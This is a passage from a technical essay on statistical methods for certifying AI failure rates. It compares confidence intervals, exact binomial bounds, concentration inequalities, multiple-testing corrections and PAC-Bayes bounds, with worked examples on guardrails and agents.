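With 100 independent questions, the 95% CLT interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage is much lower on smaller tests. If the true accuracy is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every possible number of correct answers is equally likely. The answers are therefore all right or all wrong in a fraction 2/(N + 1) of tests with N questions, which is half of tests with three questions and 18% of those with ten. In these cases the interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy. Some of the other intervals miss it too, so average coverage is about 50% with three questions and 77% with ten.

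These averages understate the problem for certification. Only 1% of the simulated models fail less than 1% of the time, so the 92.5% figure mostly describes models with moderate failure rates. For a model that fails 0.5% of the time, coverage after 100 trials is 39%. When failures are rare, the CLT needs more than the "few hundred datapoints" given as a minimum in the paper's full title. Even 10,000 trials give 39% coverage for a model that fails once in 20,000. Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a sample size above which the CLT is always safe.

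The main simulations also favour the Bayesian intervals, because they draw true accuracies from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumes, and a Bayesian interval always has the right average coverage over its own prior. When Bowyer and colleagues instead generated data from other priors and from fixed accuracies, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the CLT intervals. However, the lowest fixed failure rate they tried for a single model was 5%, far above most safety thresholds.

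Later simulations by Arawjo support the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail rate on tests of 15 to 100 items. In the same simulations, when two models were compared on the same questions, Bonett and Price's adjusted version of the standard interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and ran much faster. The Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 items.

### Why the bootstrap has the same flaw

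The *bootstrap* replaces the standard-error formula with resampling. The tester draws n results at random from the n observed results, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates the failure rate of this sample. After thousands of repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of these rates. This method seems to avoid the normal curve, and it works for quantities that have no simple formula.

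If the original test had no failures, its bootstrap resamples have none either. Every calculated failure rate is then zero, so the interval is again the single point 0. In the example of 50 trials at a 1% failure rate, bootstrap coverage therefore cannot exceed 39.5%. Running more resamples doesn't help, because they add no information about failures that the test didn't produce.

*Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes the same collapse in comparisons between models. If two models get identical scores on every sampled question, both the bootstrap and Student's t intervals for the difference between them have zero width. The paper rightly treats a standard error of zero as a fact about the sample, not as proof that the population has no variation. Empirical Bernstein intervals, a finite-sample method, keep some width because they include a term for the range of possible scores.

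The bootstrap also does poorly on small tests that have some failures. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were almost always overconfident on tests with fewer than 100 items. One variant that adds random noise to the resamples reached 95% coverage on rating-scale and continuous scores, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew.

As a simple repair, Anglin proposes adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. In simulations with 10 to 250 observations and true proportions from 50% to 95%, this raised coverage to about 95% or more. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the repaired interval runs from 0 to about 0.3%, which is reasonable, but its whole width comes from the invented failure.

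### What Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals guarantee

The *Wilson interval* fixes the standard error in a different way. For each candidate rate p, the tester calculates the standard error that would apply if p were true, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving this inequality for p gives the ends of the interval. With no failures, the upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 7.1% after 50 trials and 0.38% after 1,000. The interval cannot shrink to a single point, because every candidate rate above zero has a standard error above zero.

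The *Beta-posterior interval* starts from a prior on the failure rate. If the prior is uniform and x of n trials fail, the posterior is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The usual 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. After 1,000 trials with no failures, it runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%.

The following table compares coverage of the 95% intervals when failures are rare and the number of trials is large.

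| Expected failures in the test | Standard interval | Wilson interval | Beta-posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

The Beta interval's 0% coverage at extremely low failure rates does no harm in certification. Its lower end is above zero even after a test with no failures, so it excludes those rates, and a model with such a rate is safer than the interval suggests. The Wilson interval has a milder form of the same problem. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage falls to 83.8% when the expected number of failures is about 0.18, because a single failure pushes the lower end above the true rate.

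A certificate needs only an upper bound, so the tester would normally put the whole 5% error on that side. For the Wilson interval, this means replacing 1.96 with 1.645, which gives an upper bound of 0.27% after 1,000 trials with no failures. But a model that fails 0.27% of the time has a 6.7% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, which is more than the permitted 5%. The Wilson interval still relies on the normal approximation, so its guarantee is only asymptotic.

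If the prior correctly describes the models submitted for testing, 95% of the intervals from the Beta posterior contain the true rate at any sample size. This guarantee is exact, but it is an average over models, and coverage for a particular model can be lower. For upper bounds, a uniform prior does almost as well as an exact method. Its bound equals the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound for a test with the same number of failures and one extra trial without a failure, so the probability that it falls below a true rate p is at most 5%/(1 − p), or 5.02% when p is 0.3%.

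Other priors can be much riskier. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), for two-sided intervals on small samples, where its average coverage is excellent. It puts more weight on rates near zero than the uniform prior. After 1,000 trials without a failure, it gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.19%, but a model with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 trials about 15% of the time. When a test has few failures, a seemingly neutral prior can greatly affect the certificate.

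### The case for asymptotic methods

Exact methods have a drawback, which is clearest when the threshold is moderate. Suppose a tester runs 100 trials and certifies a model if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 10%.

| Bound | Most failures allowed | Model failing 10% of the time passes | Model failing 4% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4 | 2.4% | 63% |
| Wilson | 5 | 5.8% | 79% |
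| Standard | 6 | 11.7% | 89% |

The exact bound uses less than half of the permitted 5% risk, because allowing one more failure would exceed the limit. It therefore rejects 37% of models that fail only 4% of the time. The Wilson bound rejects 21% of them and exceeds the permitted risk by less than one percentage point. A decision-maker who treats 5% as a rough target could reasonably prefer the Wilson bound. Brown and colleagues, who judge intervals partly by their average coverage, call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless coverage must never fall below the stated level.

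The standard bound improves quickly as failures accumulate. At the same 10% threshold, its risk of false certification falls from 11.7% with 100 trials to about 6.1% with 1,000 and 5.2% with 10,000. Bowyer and colleagues agree that CLT methods are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to apply and perform no worse on large tests. Their argument is convincing for a single pass/fail rate, where every method in the table takes one line of code.

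Complicated quantities, such as the F1 score, may have no exact interval method. F1 combines a classifier's *precision* (the share of flagged cases that are real) and *recall* (another name for sensitivity). It is not an average of independent trials, so binomial formulas do not apply. Large-sample theory gives an approximate interval through the delta method, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near the estimate. Approximate intervals can still be unreliable in small samples. When only a tenth of cases were positive, Anglin found that the plain bootstrap for F1 rarely reached even 90% coverage with 30 to 100 observations.

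Asymptotic intervals can work with surprisingly little data when the assumed model fits. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how performance depends on hidden abilities shared by families of models. In its simulations with 100 to 200 families, coverage was generally close to 95%, though it was somewhat higher or lower for a few parameters. Most models this complex have no exact interval available. The simulated data came from the assumed model, so the simulations tested the large-sample approximation but not whether the model is right.

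Finite-sample methods are beginning to cover some of these quantities. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives a method for benchmarks on which a model attempts each problem n times. Its intervals are valid at every sample size for the average of any bounded function of the problems' success probabilities. One example is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When k is much larger than n, the data support only a lower bound on pass@k. If a "success" is a harmful answer, a tester can then show that persistent users face at least a certain risk, but cannot certify that the risk is below a threshold. An asymptotic formula might give an upper limit, but only by adding assumptions about problems that produced no harmful answers in the test.

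### When each kind is defensible

For a certificate based on independent pass/fail trials, the tester should use an exact upper bound. It is no harder to compute, and it keeps the risk of false certification within the stated limit when failures are rare. The main reason to use a different bound is that the decision-maker knowingly accepts a small excess risk to reject fewer good models.

To describe a failure rate or compare models, a tester can choose the interval using the expected number of failures, which is n times either the threshold or the lowest failure rate of interest. The Wilson interval is defensible when this number is at least about ten, and the standard interval when it is in the hundreds, provided that the expected number of successes is at least as large. The tester should calculate the expected number of failures before the test, because the observed number may be low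 by chance.

When no exact method exists for a quantity, an asymptotic interval is defensible if simulations show adequate coverage at the actual sample size. The simulations should include failure rates low enough that many simulated tests have no failures. A certificate that relies on such an interval should identify the guarantee as asymptotic and include the range of failure rates simulated.

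## Bounding the failure rate from a fixed test set

### Inverting the binomial test

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees x failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing x or fewer is

P(X ≤ x; p) = Σⱼ₌₀ˣ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j trials fail. This probability falls as p rises. Let δ be the permitted probability of a false bound, here 5%. The tester rules out every p that would make so few failures less likely than δ, and reports the largest p that remains. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, the exact bound of the earlier sections. For three failures in 1,000 trials it is 0.77%, because a model that fails 0.77% of the time produces three or fewer failures in 5% of such tests.

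For any test size n and true failure rate p, the probability that the bound falls below p is less than δ. To prove this, let c be the largest number of failures for which P(X ≤ c; p) is below δ. The bound falls below p only if the test produces c failures or fewer, which has probability below δ by the choice of c. If no such c exists, the bound never falls below p.

The equation has no simple solution for general x, but the bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to certify control policies that can be queried but not inspected. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 997) returns the 0.77% bound.

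### No failures and the rule of three

With no failures, only one term of the sum is left, and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. Its solution is

p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the *rule of three*: after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. The rule is always slightly conservative. At n = 30 it gives 10%, compared with an exact bound of 9.5%.

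The numerator of the upper bound depends on the confidence level and the number of failures. With no failures, it is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 3.0 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. At 95% confidence, it rises to about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Statistical software often reports two-sided 95% intervals by default, with 2.5% of the error on each side. After a test with no failures, the upper limit of such an interval is 3.7/n, which is 0.37% for 1,000 trials, compared with 0.30% for the one-sided bound.

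The zero-failure bound also covers trials that are independent but not identically distributed. In one common design, the tester takes a fixed number of prompts from each category of use, in proportion to its share of traffic. The probability of seeing no failures is then the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the failure rate for trial i. This product is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ, where p̄ is the average failure rate, because a geometric mean cannot exceed an arithmetic mean, so the bound holds for the average rate.

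### Inequalities for bounded losses

Binomial formulas need each trial to end in a pass or a fail. Some tests produce graded results instead, such as a harm score between 0 and 1, or the average failure rate over 20 paraphrases of a template. *Concentration inequalities* limit how far the average of such results can stray from its expected value. Call the result of each trial its loss, Z, and suppose that all losses lie between 0 and 1. Let μ be the expected loss and Z̄ the average over n independent trials. *Hoeffding's inequality* states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

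μ ≤ Z̄ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

If the losses lie between a and b, the added margin is b − a times as large.

The proof bounds the probability that Z̄ falls short of μ by t or more:

1. For any s > 0, the shortfall reaches t exactly when exp(sn(μ − Z̄)) reaches exp(snt). Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity reaches a level v with probability at most its expected value divided by v. The probability is therefore at most exp(−snt) times the expected value of exp(sn(μ − Z̄)).
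2. Since the trials are independent, that expected value is the product of n factors, one for each trial: the expected values of exp(s(μ − Zᵢ)).
3. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8). A quantity confined to an interval of length 1 has variance at most 1/4, and integrating this limit twice gives the exponent.
4. The probability is now at most exp(−snt + ns²/8). The choice s = 4t makes this smallest, and the result is exp(−2nt²). Setting it equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin.

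*Bernstein's inequality* uses the variance of the losses, σ², instead of the worst case of 1/4. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a version that they attribute to Bennett:

μ ≤ Z̄ + √(2σ² ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / (3n).

The tester rarely knows σ². Maurer and Pontil's own *empirical Bernstein* bound replaces it with the sample variance V:

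μ ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

This bound needs no assumptions beyond those of Hoeffding's inequality, but its final term is larger and it has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), because half of the permitted error probability covers the chance that V is misleadingly small.

### One clean test, several bounds

The table below applies these bounds at one-sided 95% confidence. The first column of results is for 1,000 pass/fail trials with no failures. The other two are for graded harm scores with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

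| Bound | What it needs besides independent trials | 1,000 trials, no failures | 1,000 graded scores | 10,000 graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | Pass/fail results | 0.30% | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Hoeffding | Losses between 0 and 1 | 3.9% | 0.059 | 0.032 |
| Hoeffding, sharper form | Losses between 0 and 1 | 0.30% | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Bernstein | The same, and the variance | 0.78% | 0.025 | 0.021 |
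| Empirical Bernstein | Losses between 0 and 1 | 0.86% | 0.033 | 0.022 |

Hoeffding's bound on the clean test is 13 times the exact one. It is loose because step 3 of the proof allows for a variance of 1/4, which is the variance of a model that fails half the time. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has a variance of about 0.003. Hoeffding's margin also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas the exact bound after a clean test shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the ratio between them grows with the length of the test. To certify a failure rate below 1%, the exact method needs 299 clean trials and Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000. For a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995 and about 1.5 million.

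Hoeffding's margin is much closer to the exact one when failures are common. If 500 of 1,000 trials fail, Hoeffding's margin is still 3.9 percentage points, and the exact margin is about 2.6.

The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter because it depends on the sample variance, which is zero after a test with no failures. The square-root term then disappears, and the whole 0.86% comes from the final term. For the ordinary Bernstein bound, the table gives the largest p that satisfies the inequality when the variance is p(1 − p), the variance of a pass/fail result.

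The sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality skips the simplification at step 3. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, state it as

P(Z̄ ≤ t) ≤ exp(−n [t ln(t/μ) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − μ))]), for t below μ.

At t = 0 the right-hand side is (1 − μ)ⁿ, so when every loss is zero this version gives the binomial bound. A tester who knows only that losses lie between 0 and 1 then gets the same bound as one who knows that each loss is either 0 or 1. When there are failures, the exact binomial method is better, and Bates and colleagues say that it should always be used for pass/fail losses.

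For graded scores, the choice of bound depends on n and the spread of the scores. In the table, the sharper Hoeffding bound and the empirical Bernstein bound agree at 1,000 scores, and the empirical Bernstein bound is lower at 10,000, once its final term has become small. Bates and colleagues recommend a betting interval, a newer finite-sample method from sequential testing, for all bounded graded losses. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, found that betting intervals were usually narrower than empirical Bernstein ones in numerical integration.

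Hoeffding's inequality remains popular because it is a one-line calculation and needs no variance estimate. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* to certify which of several recovery actions, such as retrying or replacing the agent, works best after a language-model agent has failed partway through a task. When the true gap between actions was 40 percentage points, 128 runs were enough to certify the best action 97.9% of the time. When the gap was 6 points, 512 runs produced a certificate less than 0.1% of the time, because with three actions at 95% confidence, their rule requires an observed lead of about 14 points after 512 runs of each.

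### Why the loss needs a limit

All of these inequalities require losses with a known range. The Bahadur–Savage theorem explains why some such restriction is necessary. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved it for any class of distributions that meets three conditions:

- every distribution in the class has a finite mean;
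- every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class;
- any mixture of two distributions in the class is also in the class.

For such a class, a confidence set that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ also contains each other real number with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is valid, but it is useless for locating the mean.

If a method's intervals contain the true average loss 95% of the time for every agent, the method can almost never report a useful upper limit on that loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof. As an example, suppose an agent that makes purchases loses $5 per task on average. A second agent behaves the same way, except that it loses $1 billion on one task in a million, so its average loss is about $1,005. A test of 1,000 tasks misses the disaster 99.9% of the time, and the second agent's results then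 look just like the first's. Since the intervals must contain $1,005 95% of the time for the second agent, they must also contain it at least 94.9% of the time for the first. With a rarer and larger disaster, the same reasoning shows that the first agent's interval must contain any higher figure, however high, at least 95% of the time.

If the range is known, the second condition fails, because the mean can no longer be any number. Some weaker restrictions also work. Derumigny and colleagues build finite-sample intervals for unbounded data from limits on the distribution's moments, which are averages of powers of the data. Jain and colleagues mention a similar method that needs a limit on the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Chugg and Ramdas (2025) object in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* that such knowledge is often unavailable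 or unrealistic. This objection is serious in certification, because the test is unlikely to contain the rare disaster that would violate a moment limit.

A certificate needs an upper bound on the average loss, but assuming only that losses are never negative can support only a lower bound. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) bases finite-sample tests on that assumption alone. The example above still works when losses are never negative, because it requires only that they have no ceiling.

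A valid bound can be too loose to be useful. In a simulated navigation task, GS and colleagues measured an average reward of 26.45 over 10,000 episodes, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −273.54. That margin of 300 corresponds to an assumed reward range of 20,000 points. If the task justified a range of 100 points, the margin would have been 1.5.

When harms have no upper limit, as with financial losses, a practical solution is to make two separate claims. The tester picks a cap, say $10,000, counts any larger loss as $10,000 and bounds the average of these capped losses. A second certificate bounds the probability that a task loses more than $10,000, and this bound is exact because the outcome is pass/fail. Neither bound limits the true average loss, but together they describe the risk without relying on an assumption that nobody can check.

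### Planning the number of trials

For a pass/fail certificate, the tester chooses the number of trials n and the number of failures allowed, c, before the test. The exact bound falls below the threshold τ when P(X ≤ c; τ) < δ. For τ = 1%, c = 0 and δ = 0.05, this requires 0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n must be at least 299.

A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, gets through 299 trials without a failure only 74% of the time. More generally, a zero-failure test of the minimum length passes a model with failure rate p with probability close to

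0.05^(p/τ).

The probability of passing depends only on the ratio of the true failure rate to the threshold. A model that fails 0.01% of the time therefore has the same 74% chance of passing the 2,995-trial test for a threshold of 0.1%. For a 90% chance of passing, a model's failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the threshold.

A longer test that allows some failures has more power. In each row below, the risk of certifying a model whose failure rate is exactly at the 1% threshold is just under 5%.

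| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Power at a true rate of 0.1% | Power at 0.2% | Power at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 93% | 46% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 77% |

The first allowed failure improves the test most relative to the trials it adds. It requires 58% more trials and cuts the share of models with a 0.1% failure rate that the test rejects from 26% to 8%. To find the shortest suitable test, the tester chooses the model's probable failure rate and the power required at that rate, then raises the number of allowed failures, c, until the test reaches that power. For 80% power at a true failure rate of 0.5%, the test needs about 1,940 trials and allows 12 failures.

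The number of trials needed rises steeply as the true failure rate approaches the threshold. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, tabulates the trials needed for the exact 95% upper limit to reach a given value on average. If the true rate is 5%, an average limit of 7.5% takes 312 trials and one of 5.25% takes 21,716. A developer whose model fails 0.9% of the time may find it easier to improve the model than to prove that its rate is below 1%.

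GS and colleagues provide a similar planning table for a 5% threshold at 90% confidence. Selected rows show the same effect.

| Observed failures | Fewest trials for a pass | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

These figures apply to any pass/fail test, but only if the tester commits to one row in advance. GS and colleagues suggest that testers could save effort by adding trials only while certification still looks feasible, but the exact bound does not allow for this. Suppose a tester runs 45 trials and, each time the model misses certification, extends the test to 77, then 105, then 132 trials, the minimum needed to certify a model with three failures. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time would then be certified about 20% of the time, twice the permitted 10%. Extending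 a test this way requires a sequential method.

### Certifying several hazards

Certificates often cover more than one kind of failure. Suppose a tester runs a separate 299-trial test for each of ten hazards and issues a certificate for each hazard that produces no failures. If the model is exactly at the 1% threshold on all ten, each test has a 5% chance of leading to a false certificate, and the chance of at least one false certificate is about 40%.

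The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error δ equally among K hazards, so each gets δ/K. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the overall risk stays within δ even if the hazards are closely related. The number of trials needed per hazard grows only with the logarithm of K. At a threshold of 1%, a clean test needs 528 trials per hazard for ten hazards and 757 for a hundred. The split can also be unequal, with more of the error allowed for hazards that are expensive to test.

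GS and colleagues apply the correction across nine settings of sensor and actuator noise because they want to report which settings a policy can handle. The correction can change a decision, as it did for one simulated car policy that failed in 460 of 10,000 noise-free episodes. Its uncorrected 90% bound is about 4.9%, but the corrected bound is 5.10%, so the policy did not meet the 5% threshold. Their planning table leaves out the correction, which for nine settings raises the number of episodes needed in each setting from 45 to 88, if none fail.

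No correction is necessary if the tester issues a single certificate for all the hazards, and only when the model passes every test. If at least one hazard's failure rate is at or above its threshold, the tester can issue a false certificate only if the model passes that hazard's test, which has a probability of at most 5%. However, requiring the model to pass every test reduces power. A model that fails 0.1% of the time on each of ten hazards passes ten separate 299-trial tests only 5% of the time. If each test instead has 628 trials and allows two failures, the model passes all ten 77% of the time.

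When the tester can check every trial for all ten hazards, as with ordinary conversations from a log, it is better to define a failure as the occurrence of any hazard than to add up ten separate limits. If 1,000 conversations show no failures, this definition gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the combined rate, while adding the separate limits gives 3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits in this way compounds their pessimism. The 0.30% bound also applies to each hazard individually, because none can occur more often than all of them together, whereas the Bonferroni correction would give 0.53% for each. But two failures of any kind would raise the shared limit to 0.63%, and the corrected limit for a hazard with no failures would stay at 0.53%, so the tester has to choose between the two methods before seeing the results.

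## When the model or its settings were chosen on the same data

### Picking the best of 100 settings

The exact bound assumes that the tester fixed the model before seeing the results. Suppose a developer instead tries 100 settings of a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful answers, on the same 1,000 prompts and deploys one that had no failures. The fixed-test formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.30% on that setting's failure rate. But if all 100 settings have a true failure rate of 0.5%, each has a 0.67% chance of showing no failures. If the settings fail independently of one another, there is a 49% chance that at least one shows no failures, and the developer then reports a bound that is lower than the true failure rate of every setting.

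The problem is worse if all 100 settings fail at exactly 0.3%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows that when N unsafe settings each have an independent chance δ of passing, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. For 100 settings and δ = 5%, this is 99.4%.

Settings of the same guardrail tend to fail on the same prompts, which reduces the error from choosing among them on the same data but rarely removes it. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured this error for language models solving mathematics problems. They compared recipes that differed in, for example, the prompt or the number of sampled answers in a majority vote. In each of 3,000 random splits, they picked the recipe with the fewest errors on 150 problems and used those problems to compute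 a 95% Wilson upper bound on its error rate. With 25 or 27 recipes, the bound fell below the error rate on the remaining problems in about 22% of splits. For recipes fixed in advance, this happened in an average of between 4% and 7% of splits.

### The union bound

The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction, with the permitted error δ divided among K settings instead of hazards. All K bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound for the chosen setting holds too, whatever the reason for choosing it. After n trials with no failures, this *union bound* is

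p = 1 − (δ/K)^(1/n), or about ln(K/δ)/n.

For the best of 100 guardrail settings it gives 0.76% instead of 0.30%.

| Settings tried | 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a bound of 0.30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.53% | 1,770 |
| 100 | 0.76% | 2,540 |
| 10,000 | 1.21% | 4,070 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.67% | 5,610 |

The correction again grows only with the logarithm of K, but K must count every setting the developer could have chosen after seeing the results, including those tried and abandoned. An outsider who sees only the chosen setting cannot calculate the bound.

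No method can avoid this penalty in general. Li and Long construct M recipes that all have a true error rate of 50% and make their errors independently. With a probability that doesn't shrink as M grows, the lowest measured error rate among them falls below 50% by an amount of order √(ln M / n).

### Testing the winner on fresh prompts

The developer could instead use the first 1,000 prompts only to choose a setting, and then test that setting on 1,000 new prompts. The ordinary exact method applies because the choice does not depend on the data used for the bound. If the second test has no failures, the bound is 0.30%. This approach takes 2,000 labelled prompts and 101,000 runs of the guardrail, while the union bound needs about 2,540 prompts and 254,000 runs to reach 0.30%.

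The selected model may well fail in the second test, since luck probably helped it get through the first without failures. Even so, the second test's bound stays below the union bound's 0.76% unless there are three or more failures.

Splitting the prompts can help even when only 1,000 are available. A developer who makes the choice using 500 prompts and sees no failures on the other 500 gets a bound of 0.60%. A single failure in the second half raises the bound to about 0.9%, which is worse than the union bound after a clean run on all 1,000. The developer must use the second half only once, because trying the runner-up on it after the winner fails would make it part of the selection.

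### Learn then Test

Settings often have a natural order, and a developer can use it to pay less than the union bound charges. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a setting as a problem of testing many hypotheses. Suppose the guardrail gives each answer a harm score, the candidate settings are 100 cut-offs for blocking, and the threshold on the failure rate is 1%. The method then has four steps:

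1. Before looking at the calibration set, the developer lists the candidate cut-offs. Each has a null hypothesis, which is that its failure rate exceeds 1%.
2. For each cut-off, the developer computes a *p-value*, the probability that a guardrail failing exactly 1% of the time would have so few failures. With 1,000 prompts this is 0.004% for no failures, 0.048% for one, 0.27% for two, 1.0% for three, 2.9% for four and 6.6% for five.
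3. The developer applies a rule that controls the *family-wise error rate*, which is the probability of certifying at least one cut-off whose failure rate exceeds the threshold.
4. The cut-offs that pass form the certified set. With 95% confidence all of them meet the threshold, so the developer can pick any of them for any reason, including its performance on the same data. If the set is empty, there is nothing to certify.

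The Bonferroni correction is one rule for step 3. It requires a p-value of at most 0.05%, so it certifies only cut-offs with at most one failure. *Fixed-sequence testing* is often more powerful. The developer tests the cut-offs from strictest to most lenient, each at the full 5%, which allows up to four failures, and stops at the first that does not pass. If each of the first 40 cut-offs has at most four failures and the 41st has six, the developer certifies the first 40 and can deploy the most lenient of them, which blocks the fewest harmless answers.

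This rule needs no correction because a false certificate is possible only if the first unsafe cut-off in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. The developer has to choose the order without using the calibration data. Any such order is valid, but with a poor one the developer can end up certifying very little, since an early failure ends the procedure. To reduce this risk, the developer can start at several points and divide the permitted error among them.

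Learn then Test also works for graded losses between 0 and 1, using p-values from concentration inequalities. For losses with no upper limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer p-values based on the central limit theorem, so the guarantee is asymptotic.

### From a list to a description length

Learning theorists call results like the union bound *PAC bounds*, for "probably approximately correct". A PAC bound limits the true failure rate with high probability over the draw of the sample. Hoeffding's inequality leads to the version for a finite list of K models and losses between 0 and 1. Let R(h) be the true average loss of model h and R̂(h) its observed average over n trials.

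1. For one fixed model, R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²).
2. The probability that this happens to at least one of the K models is at most K exp(−2nt²).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For 1,000 graded scores at 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for one model and 6.2 for the best of 100.

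The models need not get equal shares of the permitted error. If model h gets the share P(h), fixed before the test, and the shares add up to at most 1, the same proof works with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln K. One way to set the shares is to write each model as a string of bits, using a code in which no model's string is the beginning of another's. If L(h) is the length of the string, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the shares 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, and the bound becomes

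R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

This is the *Occam bound*, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations. The list can now be infinitely long, and the bound is looser for models with longer descriptions.

For pass/fail trials with no failures, the corresponding bound is about (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. A developer who tunes a 20-token system prompt, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, is choosing among strings of about 332 bits. After 1,000 clean trials, the exact form of the bound on the failure rate is 21%. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) point out in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that this calculation is wasteful because it gives gibberish the same prior probability as readable text. A language model's probabilities could provide a better prior, though they leave open how to construct one for research-strategy prompts.

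### PAC-Bayes

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to random mixtures of models. Let P be a distribution over models that the developer fixes before seeing the data, called the prior, and let Q be any distribution chosen afterwards, called the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible Q satisfies

kl(R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)] / n.

- R̂(Q) and R(Q) are the observed and true failure rates, averaged over models drawn from Q.
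- kl(q‖p) is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the same expression as in the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality. It measures the gap between an observed rate q and a true rate p. The upper bound is the largest p that satisfies the inequality.
- KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. It is the price of selection, and it is zero if the data did not change the distribution. If Q picks a single model, it equals ln(1/P(h)), the cost in the Occam bound.
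- The remaining logarithm is the price of confidence. It is larger than ln(1/δ) because the inequality has to hold for every Q at once.
- n is the number of trials.

Despite the Bayesian names, the guarantee does not require the prior to be correct. A poor prior makes the bound looser but not false.

For the best of 100 guardrail settings with equal prior shares, PAC-Bayes gives a bound of 1.14%, compared with 0.76% from the union bound, so it is a poor choice for a short list. It is more useful for continuous parameters, such as network weights. Any exact set of weights then has a prior probability of zero, which would make the Occam penalty infinite, but a distribution Q spread over a small region of weights has a finite penalty.

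### What compression changes for large networks

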